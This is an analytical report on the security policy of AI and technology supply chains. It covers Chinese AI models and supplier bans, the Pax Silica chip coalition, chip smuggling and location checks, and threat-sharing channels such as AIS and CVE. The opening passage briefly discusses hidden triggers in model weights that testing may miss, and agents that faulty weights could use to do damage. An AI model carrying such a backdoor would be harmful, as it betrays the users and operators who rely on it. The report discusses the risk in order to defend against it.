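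This should make testing more attractive, since testers can examine the exact file that users run, and it will not suddenly change. But a hidden trigger would still be hard to find, and people also use modified versions of the model. The American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship, and others have adapted R1 for their own purposes. CAISI's figures may not hold for these versions, and a certificate for the original would not cover them.

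A model's nationality can also be unclear. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released several smaller models that it made by distilling R1 into other developers' open models, including Llama, from the American company Meta. A ban on Chinese models would presumably cover the Llama-based versions, and a ban on models with any Chinese ancestor would also cover everything since built on them. A ban on DeepSeek's services would cover none of these models. To enforce either of the first two bans, officials would need to know each model's lineage, which is the entry in the G7's ingredients list that vendors are most likely to leave vague.

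A sensible rule would probably depend on how an organisation uses the model. A ministry that types confidential drafts into DeepSeek's app sends them to China, and testing the weights cannot prevent that. If the ministry runs the weights on an isolated machine to sort public documents, the maker's nationality matters little. Agents that can read email or change files are harder to judge, because a hidden fault in the weights could do damage even if no data goes to China.

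### Security or protectionism

The case for exclusion rests on what a state could compel Huawei or DeepSeek to do, so it does not require evidence that either company has done anything wrong. A state with that power can choose when to use it, and would have most reason to do so in a crisis, when the supplier is hardest to replace. Governments that wait for proof may therefore act too late. The Commission also argues that members should act together, because networks and supply chains cross borders and one member's lax policy can expose its neighbours.

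China calls this discrimination. At the World Trade Organization in June 2026, it argued that "non-technical risks" are an arbitrary basis for excluding companies and that the EU draft is a disguised trade restriction, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. China has a stake in the outcome and restricts foreign technology itself, but its complaint has some merit. Huawei's main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, are European and gain from its exclusion, just as American AI companies gain from warnings about DeepSeek. One way to separate security from protectionism is to ask whether a government would apply the same criteria to a friendly country. American law, for example, can compel American cloud companies to hand over data they store in Europe. A European government that objects only to China's version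 of this power needs to explain the difference, and it could reasonably start with the Prague criteria of the rule of law and security agreements.

Some of the doubts come from inside the EU. In June, the Dutch justice minister told parliament that his government was concerned about designating whole countries, given the vague criteria and the possible economic and legal consequences, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026). The headline figure is the upper estimate from a study commissioned by a Dutch–Chinese business council, which put first-year losses for Dutch businesses at between €290 million and €2.2 billion. The wide range mostly shows how much the losses depend on which suppliers the EU would ban.

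The Commission itself estimates that mobile operators will pay €3.4 to €4.3 billion a year for five years to phase out high-risk equipment, a total of roughly €17 to €21.5 billion. It also forecasts savings of up to €15.3 billion for businesses, but these come from simpler compliance rules across the whole package and will not necessarily go to the companies that have to replace equipment. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), published by Science and Technology Daily, another Chinese state publication, reports that the chief executives of 17 European operators have warned that the cost could reduce the money available for building 5G and 6G networks.

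Courts have begun to decide who bears the cost of removing a supplier's equipment. In June 2026 a Danish court awarded the network operator TDC NET 80 million kroner (about $12 million) of the 195 million it had sought, because the authorities had ordered it to remove Huawei equipment from its fibre network. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that the judges stressed that TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011 and that the order was aimed at it alone. Three months earlier, Ćapeta had taken a stricter view of when EU law requires compensation. She considered such a ban a limit on the use of property, for which a company can normally expect compensation only if the burden is disproportionately heavy. Operators in different countries could therefore bear very different shares of the cost of the same policy.

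A ministry can stop using DeepSeek's app with almost no difficulty, which helps to explain why Australia could ban it from government systems 15 days after R1 came out, while Britain allowed seven years to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks. Switching will become harder as organisations build open Chinese models into their own products. A company that has spent a year adapting one would have to choose another, adapt it and test everything again, and it may not find one as cheap.

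## Protecting chips and sensitive technology: Pax Silica

A government that bans a supplier has to buy from someone else, and some of the parts and machines needed to make AI chips have only one or two other sellers in the world. Pax Silica, which the US State Department leads, brings together countries where such sellers are based and countries that have minerals, energy or money. The members hope to depend less on China and to keep their most valuable technology from leaking to it, although their declarations do not name China.

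### From seven signatories to 25

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Asia Times reported that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended without signing, though some early reports counted them as signatories. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, India in February and the Philippines in April. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, listed 15 members before the second summit in June 2026.

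*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, from the think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August. Some sources give 24, probably because reports differed on how many parties joined at the summit. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine, but the State Department published a list of ten a day later, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Argentina, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands were among those that joined in June. Thirty-five governments also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which favours growth over strict regulation, but signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

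The EU joined on 25 June, though its hopes for the coalition differ from those of the United States. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed the coalition, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Simanjuntak's (2026) brief for the Asia Society.

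### Two versions of the first declaration

The signatories agreed to work together on investment security, reduce risky dependencies, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. In return, they would "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the whole range of AI technology. They set no deadlines and created no secretariat or budget. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the result a non-binding declaration of intent that introduced no new semiconductor policies.

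A tougher wording of the declaration also circulated that December, and NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed it as the complete declaration. Japan published a softer wording alongside its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

| Subject | Text in NE Global | Text that Japan published |
|---|---|---|
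| Dependence on suppliers | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
| Surplus production | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Who must not control sensitive technology | "countries or entities of concern" | Nobody in particular |
| Networks and data centres | "only trusted information networks" | "trusted information networks" |
| President Trump | A paragraph on his call for a new economic diplomacy | No mention |

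The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, put online in September 2026, has softer wording than NE Global's version, but the members did not tone the declaration down as they recruited after the signing. Lithuania's text matches the one that Japan attached to a statement dated 11 December 2025, the day before the summit. Australia's copy, published on 13 December, differs only in a phrase about investment security.

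The tougher version may have been an American draft. If so, the partners had it changed before they signed, most importantly by removing any description of an adversary. That would have made the declaration easier to accept for a country like Singapore, which trades heavily with China.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a second text, *The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity*, which is mainly about protection. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two categories of things the signatories want to safeguard.

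Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need. They include anything that could give a hostile actor who stole or acquired it a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems, such as ports, transport and energy networks, communications, and the platforms that coordinate them, that support those supply chains and essential services. The signatories are concerned about disruption and hostile control of these systems, and exposure of the data that passes through them.

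Those definitions are very broad. A machine for making advanced chips clearly belongs in the first category, but so might a cleaning chemical or an experienced engineer's knowledge. Export-control lists are narrower and give figures, such as a chip's processing power, so that an official can decide whether a particular product needs a licence. Using only the San Francisco definitions, officials in Tokyo and Abu Dhabi could classify the same product differently.

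The signatories also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

(Like NIST's project page, the American text has "SI" instead of "AI".)

The declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The ten governments call for stronger enforcement of their national policies, so any binding rule must come from a member's own law. A member that takes no action faces no formal penalty.

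The EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Argentina and the Philippines signed the first declaration but not the November one. They may not have been asked. The State Department called the event a "Founders Retreat", and the ten signatories were the original seven plus Qatar, the UAE and India, which had joined by the end of February. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would sign within days. The Netherlands' signature matters most for chips because the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

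### No hardware standard so far

Pax Silica has produced no known security standard for hardware. Such a standard might require AI chips to refuse unsigned firmware, require chipmakers to record which factories handled each chip, and specify how laboratories should check both. The members instead call partners, vendors and networks "trusted" without giving a test for whether they are.

A supplier from a trusted country can still ship counterfeit parts or firmware with careless errors. Buyers' only protections against these problems remain the short hardware advice in the March guidance and the G7's optional link to a hardware list.

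The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) lists standards among the things the coalition lacks, though the paper's concern is mostly commercial. An American AI product that suits one member's rules may not suit another's, and common standards would make it easier to sell. Durante, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, predicted at the start that the coalition's growth would depend on mechanisms such as financing, standards or joint procurement (Fortune, 2025). Membership has since more than tripled without a common standard, so he seems to have been wrong about what attracts new members, though such mechanisms may still be needed to keep them interested.

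The working group on security and resilience would be the obvious place to write a standard. Helberg promised "functional working groups" in January 2026, in remarks that the Hudson Institute published, and ten months later the members were proposing to set them up.

### Checking cargo in Panama

The most concrete security project is Pax Pass, a system for checking shipments, which Helberg announced in June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). It would begin in Panama, where the canal carries a large volume of trade close to the United States. The State Department hopes to extend it into a "Silicon Highway" through other countries.

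Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a system that would gather manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use cryptography to verify shipments. Software would then estimate the cargo's risk. Qualifying shipments would get faster processing, and inspectors could spend their time on the rest. Customs officers would still make decisions under their own national law.

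Suppose a Korean company ships a crate of 200 memory modules to a server factory and signs a digital record of the contents before the crate leaves. If the papers in Panama show 180 modules, or a different buyer, the signature no longer matches and an inspector opens the crate. But if the company signed a false record, the signature would still match, as it would with a false SBOM. The system would also miss goods that don't pass through Panama, such as advanced chips, which often travel by air because they are light and valuable.

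Companies will want to know who can see their shipping data and how to correct an inaccurate risk score. The State Department named no preferred standard for connecting the system to the ones ports already use, and left applicants to suggest one. That leaves room for good ideas, but every later port could have to buy the first winner's design.

The published figures for the programme's funding conflict. The department opened applications on 12 August and closed them eight days later. The public listing allowed up to three awards of up to $50 million each, or $150 million at most, but gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0. The department said it would commit up to $50 million for both the Panama pilot and its expansion. Bureaucracy Times, which noticed the discrepancy, says it does not prove the money was missing. By 17 November the publication had been unable to confirm that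 anyone had won an award or started work.

In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. The available records do not show how much of this Congress has approved or how much the department has spent. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy that covers the coalition, but the strategy would not have to list the recipients or the amounts they received.

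### Smuggled chips

Even perfect cargo checks can't stop smuggling that begins after delivery, as many schemes do. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a buyer in a permitted country can order them, claim to be the final user, and send them on. The Elcano Royal Institute reports that chips have reached China through the UAE, Taiwan and other places, and that Chinese-funded data centres in Malaysia and Singapore offered another way to use them.

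No single government can follow a chip along its whole route. The United States may know who bought it and Singapore may know when it left port, but only the next country on the route can inspect the warehouse where it might be stored. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use equipment that then went to Malaysia. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips.

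*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as fighting the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration could help members cooperate on this. For example, customs services could compare shipping records, and one member could visit a company at another's request. It helps that the UAE signed, because a country on a smuggling route can do more to stop smuggling than one that the goods don't pass through. Malaysia is not a member, so the members would have to deal with it separately.

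### Asking a chip where it is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that export-controlled AI chips be equipped with location verification before they go abroad. Sellers would have to report chips that they learned had ended up in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The bill remains a proposal. Nvidia has developed software that can estimate a chip's location, but its use is optional for customers.

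One method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Because the signal had to go there and back,

maximum distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip is not there or anywhere else in China. It is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre move at only about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route.

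A smuggler can delay a reply, but that makes the chip look further away. To make it look nearer, the smuggler would have to send an answer before the question could have reached the chip, which the random number prevents. The weak point is the secret key, because someone who extracted it could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

The result is a circle on a map, which may contain several countries. Measurements from more servers can shrink the circle, but near a border they leave very little room for delay. Almaty, in Kazakhstan, is roughly 300 kilometres from China. A chip there would have to answer a server in the same city in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China, and an ordinary network delay could use up that time.

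A slow response proves little, because the network may be congested. No response proves even less, since the chip might be in a smuggler's warehouse, in a secure data centre with no internet connection, or switched off. Either way, someone still has to check in person. The check also cannot show who is using the chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting it over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia.

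Whoever runs the servers would also gradually build a map of the AI hardware in other countries, including in government laboratories. If an American company or agency ran them, allies would probably want a say in who could see the results.

### Choosing members by what they make

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers by how freely they could buy American chips. India, Singapore and the UAE resented being placed in the second tier, which had restricted access. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, sees the new coalition as close to a reversal of that policy, because it offers partners access to the full range of AI technology and has so far attached no licence requirement.

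The Atlantic Council finds that Pax Silica chooses members more deliberately for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips and the materials for them, Australia has minerals, India has engineers, and Qatar and the UAE have energy and capital. The industrial case for this is strong. By Elcano's count, the chip supply chain has more than 50 points where one region controls over 65% of the world market. A group that includes most of those regions can deal with a shortage or a leak at its source, which a group of close allies without the right factories cannot do.

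Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, adds that the United States can combine the common declaration with separate deals suited to each partner. He considers the coalition the best available way to pursue a policy that both American parties support, but acknowledges that it has few tangible results. The early results he highlights include a training initiative with Stanford University and the Panama pilot.

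Christopher Cytera, a semiconductor executive writing for the think tank CEPA, doubted that Pax Silica's members were chosen for their capability, because Germany, the Netherlands and the EU were all outside it when he wrote. All three have since signed, which answers much of his complaint. But Canada still has not joined, despite its minerals and its place in the Five Eyes, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, takes part without having signed. Cytera also wanted clear responsibilities for each partner and specific joint projects, but the members have still agreed on very few.

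### Disagreement about China

American policy on chip sales has made it harder for Washington to ask other countries for discipline. In December 2025, the month of the first Pax Silica declaration, it allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee on the exports. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security described this as Washington expecting discipline from the coalition while making exceptions for itself.

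Elcano thinks the decision was part of a plan in which the United States lets China buy older-generation chips and the revenue helps Nvidia develop the next generation. China stays behind, but by less than before. The policy is coherent, but it may not satisfy ASML, which had to stop selling its advanced machines to China under American pressure.

Trump administration officials disagree over whether China is mainly a market, a competitor or an enemy, according to the Atlantic Council. The administration's coalition partners disagree more. Simanjuntak cites a 2026 survey by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, in which 76.8% of Filipino respondents would choose the United States over China if they had to pick one, while 66.3% of respondents in Singapore would choose China. Both countries are in the coalition, and they seem unlikely to agree quickly on a list of technology to keep from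 Chinese companies.

Most of their neighbours have not joined Pax Silica. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia signed trade agreements with Washington covering critical minerals, and Simanjuntak argues that these give them many of the benefits of joining without requiring them to take a side publicly. India joined, but Bhandari thinks it will probably keep hedging too. In June 2026, Washington suddenly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. It has since reversed the decision, but the restriction gave all of these countries another reason to be careful.

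After the San Francisco signing, China's Foreign Ministry repeated that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs around it, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The newspaper argues that separate supply chains would raise costs and slow development everywhere.

The State Department replies that Pax Silica "is not about isolating others". But Helberg told Politico that the members could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's programme of foreign infrastructure projects, by preventing China from buying ports and transport routes. On that evidence, China is right that the coalition is partly aimed at it. Its claim to defend open supply is weaker, because it refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths and in 2023 put its own export controls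 on gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

### The hub in the Philippines

The coalition's first large construction project has met a different kind of opposition. In April, the Philippines agreed to an industrial zone of about 16 square kilometres for chip manufacturing and AI in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, senators heard at an August hearing that the zone could create around 200,000 direct jobs and attract roughly $70 billion over ten years.

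Protests began in Manila in June, around Independence Day. By November, Maxwell reports, tens of thousands of people were taking part and more than 70 organisations had formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Farmers, students and activists fear that the hub will strain supplies of water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that the hub would use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough for 450,000 people at 200 litres each.

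Some protesters also object to the strategy behind the hub. The group that organised the June protest said foreign corporations and "imperialist powers" would control the supply chains that use Philippine minerals. The Australian Institute of International Affairs sees an advantage for Manila in this foreign involvement, because allies that depend on the hub would have more reason to defend the sea routes around it. That would draw them further into the Philippines' dispute with China in the South China Sea, and a factory at the hub would be a safer source of chips only while the dispute stayed peaceful.

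## Warning channels that depend on American law and money

Attackers can break into a network even if every part of it comes from an approved supplier, so allies also have to warn one another. Two of the channels they use depend on the United States. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) sends technical traces of attacks, called indicators, from one organisation's computers to another's. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that people in different countries know they mean the same one. In 2025, the law that protects AIS contributors lapsed for six weeks, and the contract for the CVE list almost ran out.

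### How an indicator travels

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, and the Department of Homeland Security set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) the following year. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share cyber threat information before the Act. Joining AIS is free and voluntary.

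Suppose a software company in Ohio finds a malicious model file on its network. The department's inspector general describes most of the route its warning would take in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

1. The company signs the terms of use and connects its software to CISA's server.
2. It takes out personal information that has nothing to do with the threat, describes the file's hash in the STIX language, and sends the description over TAXII.
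3. CISA's software looks for personal data that the company missed and passes anything doubtful to a human reviewer.
4. CISA removes the company's name, unless the company has agreed to share it.
5. CISA adds a score for its opinion of the indicator, so that recipients can filter out the weaker ones.
6. CISA places the indicator in one or more of three collections, and the recipients' software fetches it.

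Some personal data can stay in a shared threat report. In a phishing case, the attacker's email address helps others block the attack, but the victim's name does not. CISA officials told the inspector general that they had received no personal data unrelated to a threat in 2023 or 2024.

Every participant can read the public collection. The federal collection is for US departments and agencies that have signed a joint agreement, and the third is for organisations in a closer partnership with CISA. All three collections are unclassified. In 2023 CISA also sent 2,315 classified indicators to a small number of infrastructure companies, but it stopped because the technology and staff cost more than the results justified.

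Foreign governments and companies can belong to AIS, but DHS OIG names none of them, and there is no known public list. They presumably receive the public collection, since the federal one is for American agencies. They could therefore miss some indicators, because some federal agencies are reluctant to put theirs in the public collection. In 2024 the federal collection had about 364,000 more entries than the public one.

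### Fewer participants and one very large contributor

DHS OIG counts indicators together with defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks a certain attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
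| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency that had supplied about nine million stopped contributing. The Record reports that the agency left because of "unspecified security concerns". The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private security platform that joined that March and passes on its customers' reports. The platform supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one.

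The recovery is smaller than it looks. The yearly total adds the three collections together, and the platform put more than four million entries into each of the two main ones, so the total probably counts many entries twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million, which is higher than in 2023 but far below 2020.

The number of AIS participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, from 52 to 18 among federal agencies and from 252 to 87 among everyone else. The inspector general blames CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep them. CISA officials said sharing among federal agencies is also weak because some agencies lack the money or staff for automated sharing, and others want to share only within their own sector, which AIS does not allow. They added that many commercial security products do not support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, so an agency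 may be unable to load the indicators into its own tools. AI companies have no group in AIS either, which is one argument for the proposed AI threat centre.

There is less evidence about what participants think. The inspector general asked 135 of them, and only ten replied, all private organisations. Those ten found AIS useful, but participants who rarely used it had less reason to answer. AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. There is no known count of the attacks it has prevented, though the cost would be small if it had stopped even one serious attack on a power grid.

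### Protection from lawsuits

A company that reports an attack may hand over logs containing customers' data, and a customer could sue it for doing so. The 2015 Act requires courts to dismiss such a suit if the company followed the Act's rules, including the one on removing personal information. The Act also lets competitors exchange warnings without breaking antitrust law, and it exempts what companies tell the government from freedom-of-information requests.

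The protection covers a company that shares with the US government or another company, but the Act's definitions leave out foreign governments. An American company can therefore warn CISA under the Act and leave CISA to warn the Japanese government. If the company warned the Japanese government directly, it would have to rely on other laws for protection.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, just as US government funding ran out and the government shut down. Congress revived it in mid-November, but only until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September. At the start of September, Congress extended it again, to 11 December (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act once more and fund the government until 19 March (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would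 get a brief reprieve*). Accounts differ on how often the law has lapsed. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak writes of "a handful".

Almost everyone involved wants a longer renewal. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years, and business groups want ten. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, chair of the Senate committee responsible, who insists that any long renewal include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to replace Paul as chair.

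### What the lapse did, and what people expected it to do

Most of what officials and companies have said about the lapse is prediction. A coalition of 35 industry groups warned that sharing could suffer without the protection (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). CISA officials also thought the volume of indicators would probably fall if the Act expired. The industry groups want legal protection for their own members, so they have an interest in the prediction. It is still plausible, because a company's lawyers can stop it from sharing, and they have to consider what happens if the Act has expired by the time a customer sues.

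There are no known figures on how much companies shared during those six weeks. Total AIS volume would be a poor measure because a single platform supplied most of it, so a change among the other contributors could go unnoticed. CISA had no plans to close AIS if the Act lapsed, so contributors could keep sending indicators, but without the Act's protection.

The measured decline came earlier, between 2020 and 2023, when the Act was in force, so legal protection was evidently not enough to keep participants. They may still need it, especially for the warnings that companies send one another outside AIS, which the Act also covers and nobody counts. The six-week gap is also weak evidence of what a permanent one would do, because many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law and saw no reason to change their habits.

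Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State called the repeated short extensions counterproductive in a comment to The IT Nerd. A company deciding whether to connect its network to AIS has to plan years ahead, but since November 2025 Congress has never guaranteed the protection for more than about eight months at a time.

### More information or more noise

Losing a channel would matter less if others carried the same warnings. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing threat-intelligence feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators.

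*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of malware hashes. Most addresses appeared in only one feed, and even similar feeds often shared only about 10% of their entries. When checked against independent records of computers that were scanning the internet for targets, most feeds listed fewer than 2% of them. Larger feeds were not reliably better.

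Paying for a feed does not solve this. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 attack groups that both vendors tracked, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4%. When the same indicator appeared in both vendors' feeds, one vendor published it about a month after the other on average.

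A method that ecologists use to count fish can show how much two such vendors might be missing. Suppose each has 1,000 indicators for one attack group, and 40 of them match. If both vendors drew at random from the same pool, then

estimated pool = 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25,000

Together the vendors would hold 1,960 different indicators, less than 8% of the pool, so almost any new feed would add information. But the 40 matches could also mean that many of the entries are false alarms. If half of each vendor's entries were, the pool of real indicators would be 500 × 500 ÷ 40, or 6,250. The vendors also do not sample at random, since one may have most of its customers in Europe and the other in Asia. A low overlap therefore shows that feeds differ, but not whether the differences are useful.

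A DHS inspector general's review of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2019 and 2020 found that the quality of its indicators "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. More recently, participants told CISA that they could cope with the volume but struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their sector. A firewall can hold a limited number of entries, so a hospital that loads a hundred thousand unsorted addresses may have to leave out the ten that threaten hospitals. CISA's opinion scores help to remove doubtful entries, but they do not show which ones are relevant to a hospital.

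Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence and found that they worried more about their analysts' time than about poor coverage. For such users, an ally's feed is worth adding if someone has already sorted it and explained what each indicator means. Without that work, even a feed with new information can fail to help them.

### How a flaw gets its number

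The CVE list needs less sorting because each entry concerns a known flaw in a named product. The list dates from 1999. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, runs it with funding from CISA.

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the product's maker. Many large makers are CVE Numbering Authorities, which can issue CVE numbers themselves. NIST describes these authorities as an international group of vendors and researchers. The authority decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability. If so, it assigns a number and publishes a record of the affected product and versions, usually once a fix is ready. If no authority covers the product, MITRE can issue the number. Sometimes two authorities each think the other is responsible. In November 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which advises the programme, discussed a trial called "Dibs" for settling such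 cases.

For example, CVE-2025-32434 identifies a flaw in PyTorch, a software library that many AI developers use. The flaw let code hidden in a model file run even when the user chose a loading option meant to block it. A ministry in Berlin and a bank in Seoul can both search their systems for that number, even if their vendors describe the problem in different languages. The number contains no technical information, so it is useful only as long as everyone uses the same one.

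### The funding scare of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, told the CVE Board that the government's contract with MITRE was about to expire and that service could be interrupted. He expected an interruption to damage national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. The message leaked almost immediately, according to runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025), written by a board member. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the existing CVE list would stay online but that no new entries would be added after 16 April.

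CISA extended the contract at the last minute. The Record reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension ran for 11 months, until 16 March 2026. The list never stopped, so the scare showed how many people depended on it but not how much harm an interruption would have done. The harm would probably have been small at first, because old entries would have remained and some authorities had numbers in reserve. After a few months, defenders would have had no common names for new flaws.

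CVE's funding now looks more secure. In January, the CVE Board (2026) heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well past that month. CISA and MITRE then renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member, told CSO Online that CVE used to compete for whatever was left over in CISA's budget and now has a protected place in it (*CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, 2026). His account is second-hand, because the contract is secret even from the board. MITRE has refused one member's repeated requests for it.

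Even protected funding in one agency's budget depends on that agency and on Congress. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 lawmakers planned to use the annual defence bill to write CISA's role in the programme into law. This would make it harder for an official to drop the programme quietly. In January, several board members had been uneasy about detailed legislation, and in August CISA's officials warned that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting. A short law that guaranteed the funding and left the technical rules to the programme would address most of these concerns.

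### Alternatives in Europe and elsewhere

The scare persuaded several organisations to prepare substitutes. Some board members set up the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that would have taken over the work and reduced its reliance on one government. Once the funding improved, the foundation began to reconsider. Allor, one of its founders, suggested that it could work with the existing programme rather than fight to take it over.

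ENISA launched a European vulnerability database with its own identifiers, which also supports reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. However, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, the database's entries are based on CVE numbers, and ENISA is part of the CVE programme. If MITRE stopped its CVE work, Europe would keep the website and staff but would have to replace much of its supply of new records.

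Luxembourg's national response centre, CIRCL, went further with a decentralised system called GCVE, in which approved organisations issue their own numbers instead of drawing them from a central stock. The system reserves the prefix 0 for existing CVE entries to stay compatible with them, so the PyTorch flaw becomes GCVE-0-2025-32434. CIRCL also leads the development of MISP, free software that organisations use to exchange indicators directly between their own servers. European allies therefore already have the tools to run both kinds of channel without the US government, although having the tools does not guarantee that organisations will contribute.

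### Flaws found by AI

AI is making the list much longer. The programme had published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year, about 260 a day. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA told a conference in April that the programme was "at a turning point", because some AI tools find valid flaws and others find things of less value. Days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

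A longer list does not necessarily mean that products have become more dangerous, since the flaws existed before anyone found them. But each report takes time to check, number and fix. Participants at a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July described heavier workloads at each of these stages. The CVE Board has also discussed a rise in poor or unconfirmed reports, including duplicates, reports written with AI, and reports that students submitted for coursework. The programme relies mostly on what numbering authorities attest, so a careless authority can publish a flaw that nobody has reproduced.

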